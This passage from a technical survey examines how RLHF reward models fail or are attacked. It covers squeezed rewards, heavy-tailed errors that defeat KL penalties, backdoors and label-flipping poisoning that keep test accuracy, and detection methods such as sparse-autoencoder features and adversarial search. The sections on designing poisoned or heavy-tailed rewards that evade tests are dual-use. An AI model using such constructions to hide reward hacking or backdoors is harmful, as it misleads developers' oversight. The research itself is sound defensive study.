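Theory suggests that the division should matter most for a reward like the squeezed one. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) prove that under mild conditions GRPO converges faster than a basic policy gradient method that omits the division. However, their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically significant difference between normalization schemes, which they explain by saying that the benefit requires prompts to differ. A reward with normal scores on half the prompts and scores a thousand times smaller on the rest makes them differ greatly.

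The division can't help when all the scores in a group are equal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that this happened in 59% of the 16,882 steps of a GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight responses per group. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. The rewards in Theorem 3 cause the same problem, because a group in which every response scores −1 has no differences to amplify. GRPO can therefore correct for scores compressed into a narrow range, but not for low variance that arises because good responses are too rare to appear in the group.

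Stretching can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This should matter less for a deliberately squeezed reward, because multiplying finished scores by 0.001 shrinks their noise by the same factor. The problem is worse when an ordinary reward model gives the responses nearly equal scores, because GRPO then turns small random differences into full-sized updates.

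Some developers also leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how the three methods treat the group standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a squeezed reward would still slow its training.

### Log-loss can reveal the squeeze

Unlike preference accuracy, held-out log-loss depends on the size of the gap between scores. With a gap of 0.001, the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.001)), or 0.50025. The loss is −ln(0.50025), or 0.6926, almost the same as the ln 2 = 0.6931 from giving each label a probability of 0.5. With the true gap of 1, the loss would be 0.313.

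If the labels always favour the truly better response, multiplying all four true rewards by 0.001 raises the average log-loss over the six pairs from 0.207 to 0.692. The faulty proxy from the first section has a lower loss than this squeezed reward, at 0.37, even though it gets one pair wrong and so has an accuracy of only 83%. If the squeeze affects only half of the prompts, as in the Pythia experiment, the average loss is 0.45, which is suspiciously high for a model that gets every pair right.

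A loss near 0.693 does not prove that a reward model is bad. Its scores may be in smaller units because it was trained with a different objective. A tester can correct for this by multiplying all the scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss. This makes a uniformly squeezed reward look good, which is reasonable because a developer can apply the same constant before training. But if a reward is squeezed on only half of the prompts, no single constant suits both halves, because real labels are noisy.

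The choice of test pairs also matters. In the table at the start of this section, the squeeze affects only the pair A–B. If the test includes each of the six pairs equally often, the squeezed proxy has a loss of 0.226, barely above the true reward's 0.207, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.95 when each response counts equally. If the pairs are drawn from the starting policy, nearly all those with two different responses are A–B, so the loss on them is about 0.69. The correlation over that policy's responses is only 0.14.

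However, to keep perfect accuracy, a designer who squeezes the scores of the policy's likely responses must also squeeze the scores of all other responses in the same range of true reward. If the policy's likely responses have true rewards between 2 and 3 and their scores differ by only 0.001, every other response with a true reward in that range must also get a score within that 0.001. Benchmark pairs similar in quality to the policy's own responses would therefore reveal the squeeze, but not pairs in which at least one response is clearly better or worse than anything the policy usually writes.

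Reward variance is easier to measure than log-loss or accuracy because it requires no preference labels. Razin and colleagues estimated it from ten responses to each of 500 prompts. A tester should look at the values for individual prompts, because an average of 0.111 could come from a modest spread on every prompt or from almost no spread on half of them and a larger spread on the rest.

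## Rare, very large errors and the limits of a KL penalty

A reward whose scores are too close together barely changes the policy, but a few scores that are far too high can make the KL penalty ineffective. This penalty is the usual safeguard against a faulty reward model, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. It is meant to keep the policy near the reference policy, where the proxy reward is roughly right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

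### Light and heavy tails

The error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Its tail is heavy if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that exp(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Otherwise the tail is light.

A normal distribution has a light tail. If its standard deviation is 1, the probability of an error above 10 is about 10⁻²³. A distribution in which the probability of an error above x is 1/x² has a heavy tail. With that distribution, the probability of an error above 10 is 1%, and the probability of an error above 10,000 is still 10⁻⁸.

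### A large gain for almost no KL divergence

Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy equals the true reward for all but one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses. On the remaining responses, the proxy is too high by an amount unrelated to the true reward. Across all responses, the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x of at least 100.

Now change the policy so that it gives responses with errors above 10,000 with probability 0.001 instead of 10⁻⁸, and keep everything else in proportion. Each of these responses adds at least 10,000 to the proxy reward, so the average rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is

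0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0105 nats

Moving less probability onto larger errors gives a bigger gain for less divergence:

| Errors above | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in proxy reward (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 1,000 |

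The average true reward stays at 0.5 because the errors are unrelated to it. Even if every flawed response had a true reward of 0, the first change would lower the average only to 0.4995. The policy hardly gets worse, but it doesn't improve either, and someone looking only at the proxy reward would think training had been a huge success.

A stronger penalty does not help. With λ = 1,000, the second change adds 1.7 to the penalty and at least 100 to the reward. For any λ, errors far enough out in the tail add more reward than penalty, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

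### The theorems and their assumptions

Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. If the proxy reward has such a distribution under the reference policy, then for any target M and any small ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. Their proof gives a total probability of c/t to rewards above t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

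(c/t) × ln(1 / P(reward > t))

With the 1/x² tail, this equals 2c × ln(t)/t, which approaches zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x), it stays near c, and with a normal tail it grows with t. The result also applies to language models because a model only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. Some policy can therefore produce whatever distribution over texts the proof needs.

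Another theorem shows that if the true reward has a light tail, the possible gain in its average falls to zero as the KL divergence does. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). At 0.0017 nats, that is 0.06 standard deviations. Their proof uses the average of exp(t × reward). If the reward has a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every positive t, so the proof gives no limit.

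Together, the two results mean that a policy can have an enormous proxy reward, a KL divergence near zero and no more true reward than the reference policy. They require the true reward to have a light tail, but it need not be independent of the error. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the argument on LessWrong, asked in the comments what happens if the error and the true reward both have heavy tails. The reply was that anything could then happen to the true reward, because KL divergence hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity.

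The paper also proves that if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy for a penalty of strength λ raises the mean of each by 1/λ, so half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The theorem also assumes that an optimal policy exists at every λ, which requires tails lighter than any exponential. If the error has the tail exp(−x), the objective has no maximum when λ is 1 or less.

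Independence is the least realistic assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that a natural weaker assumption is not enough. Let the true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Let the error be normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The error then has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy reward almost always comes from a large error, which occurs only when the true reward is at most 1. If someone keeps only responses above a proxy threshold and raises the threshold, the average true reward therefore never grows beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass.)

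This may explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in reward models whose tails may well have been light. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the responses with the largest errors tend to have features people dislike.

### What the test scores show

In the example with the 1/x² tail, preference accuracy on pairs from the reference policy is 99.99%, however large the errors are.

Log-loss and correlation can reveal the large errors only if the test set contains a flawed response. A test set of 2,000 pairs has a 67% chance of containing none. If it contains one and the label favours the other response, the loss on that pair is about 100 or more, which raises the average loss by at least 0.05. The correlation over all 4,000 responses falls from 1 to 0.2 or less. As the sample grows, the correlation would tend to 0 because the proxy's variance is infinite.

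A designer could make detection much less likely by starting the tail at 1,000 instead of 100. Only one response in a million would then be flawed, but the gains and KL divergences in the earlier table would stay the same.

| | Errors from 100 up | Errors from 1,000 up |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that 2,000 pairs include a flawed response | 33% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a jump in log-loss | 18% | 0.2% |
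| Correlation with no flawed response in the sample | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with one flawed response in the sample | 0.2 or less | 0.05 or less |

A designer can also give an existing reward model a heavy tail without changing any ranking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, do this by raising the size of each score to a power and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. Preference accuracy stays the same, but the change would be obvious in the log-loss. If the model wrongly scored one response 3 and a better one 2, the loss on that pair would be about 6,300 after the change.

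### Would training find the errors?

The theorems prove that bad policies exist but do not prove that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow very large, in which case true reward may also rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy that already earns a huge proxy reward can then gain more by making its errors more severe, and it loses little if its other responses get worse.

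A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that someone would notice, because training has to sample the extreme responses and their rewards would be obvious outliers. In the example, 100,000 samples from the reference policy would include about ten flawed responses, each scoring at least 100, while no normal response scores above 1. The post had said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions. The reply to the commenter changed "impossible" to "difficult" and added that the main concern was future training methods in which people cannot see the rewards. The objection is a good one if developers look at the highest rewards during training, which takes very little work.

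Kwa and colleagues produced the failure in a real training run. They used a reward model as the true reward and created a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". They trained Pythia-1B on this proxy with PPO, a common policy gradient method, and adjusted the penalty to keep KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This error is easier to find than a secret string because each extra "the" raises the reward a little, so the policy can reach the extreme responses gradually.

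They also tested best-of-n on artificial distributions, with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, the true reward rose steadily as n increased. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it peaked when n was between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to the powers 6, 8 and 10, and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed. However, they used GRPO, which usually divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group of eight, this keeps every score less than 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, however large the raw score is. The experiment shows that stretching the top scores does damage, but it probably does not test the unlimited rewards in the theorem.

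### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling alone. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how heavy the distribution's tail is.

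The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear. They had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail.

Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimization method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing it was about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average reward by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

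They conclude that the models are consistent with light-tailed error. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary reward models, though they tested only two and measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. It would be weak evidence about a reward model deliberately built to have rare, very large errors. If one response in a million is flawed, a sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of including one, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues say that public reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they found heavier tails when they trained a policy to attack one with meaningless token sequences.

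### Bounded rewards

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a bound for errors that lie within an interval of width M. The gap between average proxy reward and average true reward then changes by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

With M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.0105, the change is at most 0.07, so a tiny divergence can no longer produce a huge false gain. The bound does not guarantee that the true reward improves. A bounded error on rare responses can still ruin a policy if the penalty is weak enough, as it did for the proxy with set B.

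The limit has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer instead applies a bounded function to the average reward, nearly optimal policies are no better than the reference policy. A huge average then scores only slightly higher than a large one, so a policy does best by keeping KL divergence close to zero and getting its reward from rare errors. They also warn against limiting a true reward that is heavy-tailed. In a stock-trading system, for example, clipping would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward.

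Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to the starting model's, correcting for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
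| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference response | 70.8% |

The sigmoid in the last row turns the lead into the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats the reference response. It rises steeply at first and then levels off, so the policy gains little from raising an already high score. Clipping probably failed because its limits were based on a running mean and standard deviation, so they could rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced the damage.

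These results support bounded rewards, but they are not evidence of heavy tails. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to better learning by PPO's critic, a network that predicts rewards and learns poorly when they are very large. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

### Penalties other than KL

KL divergence fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's, whereas χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. Across the three changes in the first table, KL divergence falls from 0.0105 to 0.0002 nats, while χ² rises from 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000.

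Some alternatives to a KL penalty are no better. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a broad family of penalties that includes total variation distance. Moving 0.001 of probability onto outputs with very large errors adds about 0.001 to this distance, whether the errors are above 100 or above a billion.

Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α = ln(average of (new probability / reference probability)^α) / (α − 1)

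The average is over responses from the reference policy. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each response by an exponential of its reward. Under a Rényi limit, it drops responses whose reward is below a threshold and weights the rest by a power of how far their reward exceeds it, so extreme scores count for much less. In the experiments with rewards raised to a power, true reward usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties with orders from 2 to 10.

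Their theorem bounds the gain in proxy reward for any fixed Rényi budget. It covers tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not 1/x². The bound contains a constant that stays positive when the divergence is zero, so it rules out infinite gains but doesn't show that small gains are real.

With the 1/x² tail, a Rényi budget of order 2 does not bound the average error, because the error has infinite variance, but the average grows extremely slowly as the policy uses larger errors. With a χ² budget of 0.01, a policy that uses errors up to 10¹⁰⁰ can raise the average by only about 2. At order 3, Hölder's inequality gives a true bound, and a divergence of 0.1 keeps the average error below 0.6.

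Another option, which the LessWrong post recommends, is to cap how many times more likely the policy can make any response than the reference policy does. Best-of-n does this automatically, because it makes a response at most n times as likely. In the example, best-of-16 returns a flawed response 0.16% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.94. With n = 100,000, it almost always returns a flawed response, and the average falls back to 0.5.

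A KL penalty can fail even without heavy-tailed errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume bounded rewards and still find KL too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from limited data. They prove that with a χ² penalty, the amount of data needed to compete with a given good policy depends on how well the data covers that policy, not on how well it covers the worst-covered policy available.

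With an ordinary reward model, the practical difference between KL and χ² penalties can be small. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the best KL penalty raised true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94 with less variation between runs.

A χ² penalty can also fail if a developer sets its strength from a test score. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, the recommended strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. In the example, a developer whose test happened to include no flawed responses would measure r = 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They treat r as a setting that a developer can lower to be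 more cautious, but a developer who used the measured value of 1 would again get no protection.

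## Poisoned reward models that keep their test accuracy

In every construction so far, the designer could set the scores directly. Attackers usually have less control and may only be able to alter some of the preference data on which a developer trains a reward model. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

A poisoned reward model can keep its test accuracy if it misbehaves only when the prompt contains a chosen cue, such as an unusual word. Without the cue, it ranks responses normally. With the cue, it prefers the response that people would reject. Such a hidden switch is a backdoor. If a share q of the test prompts contains the cue, then

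test accuracy = (1 − q) × (accuracy on ordinary prompts) + q × (accuracy on cued prompts)

An attacker can choose a cue that nobody else would write. Then q is 0, and the accuracy on cued prompts has no effect on the result.

A larger test would eventually have exposed set B, because the policy gave those responses with a small but positive probability. Collecting more ordinary prompts does not expose a backdoor, because ordinary prompts never contain the cue. The cue's absence from ordinary prompts doesn't limit the harm, since anyone who knows the cue can add it to every prompt they write.

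### An annotator with a secret cue

Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker is one of the annotators who write prompts for a developer and mark which of two answers is less harmful. The attacker wants the final language model to comply with any harmful request that contains a particular cue, and to behave safely otherwise so that nobody notices. They do not write the answers or take part in the later reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model for scoring. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning.

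They simulated this attacker by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They tested the resulting reward models on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the cue. The table gives preference accuracy against the correct labels, in percent.

| Share of data altered | 7B model, ordinary prompts | 7B model, cued prompts | 13B model, ordinary prompts | 13B model, cued prompts |
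|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

With 2,200 pairs, chance moves accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, so the small differences on ordinary prompts mean little. Altering 212 comparisons was enough to push accuracy on cued prompts below 50%. At 10%, the 7B model's accuracies with and without the cue add up to about 101%, as expected if the cue reverses nearly every verdict. The model also tended to be most badly wrong with the cue on the pairs where it was most confident without it. Six other cues worked about as well, so a tester can't narrow the search to one type of cue.

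These tests used correct labels. A developer who instead sets aside part of the poisoned data for testing might prefer the poisoned model. If 5% of the test pairs are also altered, the poisoned 7B model matches the attacker's labels on 71.8% of the altered pairs, while a clean model matches only 26.7%. Over the whole test, the poisoned model scores 74.3% and the clean one 70.8%.

### Why the policy often stays safe

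Rando and Tramèr found the policy much harder to corrupt than the reward model. They trained 7B and 13B policies against the 7B reward models with PPO, then used a clean reward model to judge the answers to 224 test prompts with and without the cue. The policies became harmful on cued prompts only when at least 5% of the data was altered, ten times the share needed to break the reward model. On ordinary prompts the answers stayed about as harmless as before, so a policy with the backdoor would also pass an ordinary safety test.

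A share of 3% was enough if training went through the prompts twice, or if all the altered comparisons concerned one harmful topic. The one-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics. The backdoor was weaker after two passes at 3% than after one pass at 5%, even though the policy saw more cued prompts, so the share of cued prompts seems to matter more than their number.

Even the reward model's accuracy on cued prompts does not explain the threshold. Accuracy was 30.4% with 4% of the data altered and 28.2% with 5%, but only the reward model trained with 5% altered produced a clearly harmful policy. A tester who knew the cue would have found both reward models about equally bad.

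The reward model's failure doesn't automatically carry over to the policy, because the policy generates its own responses during reinforcement learning. The attacker can mislabel answers in the preference data but can't choose what the policy samples later. If the policy almost always refuses harmful requests, training rarely finds a harmful answer to reinforce, just as it may never find set B.

Training on the other prompts also weakens the attack. With 0.5% of the data altered, only one training prompt in 200 contains the cue, and the reward model rewards harmless answers on the other 199. The same parameters produce all the answers, so this training probably makes the policy safer on cued prompts too. More poisoning raises the share of cued prompts and makes the reward model favour harmful answers by a wider margin. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF also resists poisoning because human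 annotators often disagree, so it already has to tolerate many inconsistent labels.

Newer experiments suggest that a poisoned reward model is even less dangerous on its own. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned each training stage separately. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, altering 5% of the preference data had no meaningful effect on the PPO policy if the earlier fine-tuning data was clean. Rando and Tramèr also altered the fine-tuning data, but they report that their attack works without this step. The two studies used different models, fine-tuning data and measures of harm, so it is unclear why they disagree.

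Sanderson and colleagues also tried the opposite case, altering 2% of the fine-tuning examples that teach the model to refuse. The fine-tuned model complied with over 90% of cued harmful requests. PPO with a clean reward model reduced this rate to almost zero, but when they poisoned the reward model too, the harmful behaviour persisted. Fine-tuning had presumably made the policy likely to give harmful answers to cued prompts, and the poisoned reward model could reinforce them. A developer who tested each dataset's effect separately would have judged both nearly harmless.

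The policy has less protection when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In the same study, altering 2% of the pairs for DPO made the Qwen3 model comply with every cued test request.

### Flipping labels without a cue

An annotator may be able to change labels but not prompts. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic threat. Without a cue, the flipped labels contradict honest labels on similar pairs. If 90% of honest labels favour A over B and an attacker flips a random tenth of all labels, 82% still favour A. The best-fitting gap between their scores falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still ranks first. To reverse the ranking, the attacker has to flip most labels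 on some recognizable kind of pair. Accuracy falls if that kind of pair is common in the test set.

Entezami and Naseh (2025) measured such a fall in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*. They imagined a dishonest training platform that flips the labels on pairs involving hate speech, about a quarter of their 6,192 comparisons. When the platform flipped all of these labels, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for a reward model based on DistilBERT and from 66.7% to 63.4% for one based on GPT-2. If a quarter of the test pairs also involve hate speech and the whole drop comes from them, the first model's accuracy on those pairs fell by about 27 points.

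A developer would notice a drop of 6.6 points only if they knew what accuracy to expect, and smaller attacks are harder to notice. When the platform flipped a quarter of the hate speech pairs, or about 6% of all the data, accuracy fell by only 2.1 and 1.0 points. Yet policies trained on the DistilBERT version of the resulting reward model already gave answers that a clean reward model scored noticeably differently. All the policies had under a billion parameters, and the size and form of the change varied between them, so these experiments don't establish how much the attack would damage a large model.

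Flipping labels to target one quality can also leave most of a benchmark untouched. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once, helped them find 32 features related to safety. They used these features to choose a small number of labels to flip. Reward models retrained on the altered data had a much lower safety score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, but almost the same chat score, so a developer who checked only the chat score would miss the attack.

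*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the effect of a single flipped label on the learned policy is hard to predict. But it derives a simple rule for a restricted form of DPO, in which each flip shifts the training gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current policy.

### Bad advice in one domain

A reward model can also learn a harmful preference from a narrow set of examples and apply it much more widely. Researchers first saw this in language models and called it emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested it in two leading public reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model was fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer labelled as better. The harmful answers sounded plausible and were similar to the good ones in length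 and caution.

They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, sport and relationships. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models could not succeed just by recognizing the style of the earlier pairs. The benchmark in the table is RewardBench 2, where most tests require a reward model to pick the best of four responses.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful advice | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
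|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, original | 0% | 83.8 | 96.3 |
| Llama-based, after financial pairs | 97.6% | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama-based, after medical pairs | 87.6% | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen-based, original | 0% | 77.9 | 94.0 |

The benchmark score fell by about five points, which would give someone comparing the altered model with the original a reason to investigate. But both altered models still score higher overall than the original Qwen-based model, so someone choosing a download by overall score would pick either of them over a model that never preferred the harmful advice. Someone choosing by safety scores would pick the original Qwen-based model instead.

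The harmful preference was broad but not universal. The altered models preferred the harmful answer in 37% and 17% of the pairs written for eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, compared with 0.5% for the original. They still got most of the benchmark's safety questions right. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had probably learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

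As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. This copy scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the 799 pairs, so most of the effect came from the harmful content. But all the fine-tuned models, including the control, had a score range three to six times narrower on every part of the benchmark. As with the squeezed reward, a narrower range does not lower accuracy but could slow training.

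The narrower range helps explain how so little data could reverse the preference. The reward depends on the angle between the model's internal representation of an answer and a fixed direction, and a smaller angle gives a higher reward. In the original Llama-based model, sound answers were on average 14.9 degrees closer to this direction than harmful ones. The politeness training reduced this gap to 1.2 degrees. After harmful training, harmful answers were closer by 1.1 to 1.4 degrees. After 10 of 63 training steps, most of the original gap had closed, but the model preferred harmful advice in at most 8% of pairs. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the reversal requires this narrowing.

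They did not train a policy on any of these reward models. A backdoor has less effect when few training prompts contain its cue, but that would not protect a policy here, because the harmful preference applies to ordinary requests for advice. If the policy almost never gave harmful advice, though, there would still be little for the reward model to reinforce.

### Poisoned preferences and a better benchmark score

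In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied data that plants a backdoor and also raises a benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. Most of their experiments concern supervised fine-tuning, but they also trained two language models with DPO on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The cue was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the poisoned pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude toward it.

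| Measure (before → after DPO) | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |
| Poisoned training pairs where the model favours the poisoned answer | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get a negative answer | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |

Both models scored higher on helpfulness after DPO than before it, but most of the data was clean and probably caused the gain. Clean data alone might have raised the score more. In the supervised experiments, more poison meant a smaller gain on an unaltered benchmark. A developer who saw only the 18-point rise for Qwen2.5-7B would still have a good reason to keep the data.

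The poisoned preference barely affected the answers Qwen2.5-7B generated, even though the model favoured the poisoned response on 99.6% of training pairs. One explanation Wu and colleagues offer is that DPO optimizes a relative preference. If a model first gives the rejected response a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the poisoned one 10⁻²⁵, training can reverse their order without making the poisoned response likely. The 99.6% may also partly reflect memorization, since the model trained on those pairs.

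### Searching the data and the model for poison

Searching the training data for harmful text doesn't work because safety datasets deliberately include many harmful prompts. Wu and colleagues tested two automatic filters on their supervised data, one that flags unusual text and one that flags examples the trained model predicts poorly. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the first caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. The second did no better because the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. Reversing the filters might help, but an attacker could prepare for that too.

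A model's internal features give a much clearer signal, at least for a known cue. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined the public version of Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model with 10% of its data altered. The cue reversed 92.5% of the verdicts the model had originally got right on the Anthropic data. The paper then tested whether a small classifier could distinguish these reversed pairs from ordinary ones. The classifier was right 54.3% of the time using the model's raw internal activity, little better than guessing, and 92.7% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder.

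The same features can also be used to repair the model without retraining it. Suppressing the 200 features most strongly activated by the cue restored the correct verdict on 95.1% of the reversed pairs, and the verdict stayed correct on 95.6% of ordinary pairs. Suppressing 200 random features restored the correct verdict on only 14.1% of the reversed pairs, so the backdoor depends on a fairly specific set.

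However, finding these features and training the classifier both required examples that contained the cue. A developer who had such examples could expose the backdoor by measuring accuracy on them. The detector would be useful if it could find a cue the developer did not know about, but the study did not test this. It did test the method on new variants of other disturbances, using an unpoisoned reward model. Detection accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the misleading phrases attached to the answers had new wording, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases.

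Ordinary reward models also have unstable preferences, so instability doesn't prove poisoning. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, gave unpoisoned 7B reward models two similar instructions that required different responses. The models scored the matching response higher only 53.6% of the time, compared with about 83% for people. Policies trained on more consistent reward models gave more useful responses, so a consistency test can be worthwhile even when nobody suspects an attack.

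## Searching for errors in reward models that top the benchmarks

In most of the cases so far, someone deliberately put the error into the reward. Reward models that nobody has tampered with may contain similar errors, even if they score well on benchmarks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that searches for these errors by training a policy to write bad responses that a chosen reward model scores highly.

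### How Adv-RM works

Adv-RM needs two reward models, the target and a second one that serves as a check. It rescales both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy starts out as an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

target's score − w × second model's score

This applies only to responses that the target scores above the ordinary model's average for the same prompt. Any other response gets a large penalty.

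The weight w is 8, 10 or 12. With w = 10, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model gets a reward of 21, while a response that scores 3 and 1 gets −7. The policy therefore learns to write responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores as low as possible. With equal weights, it could also get a high reward for a good response that both models score highly, as long as the target's score is much higher.

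A filter then keeps a response only if the target scores it above the prompt's average and the weighted difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean for ordinary responses. If these differences are roughly normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would meet the second condition.

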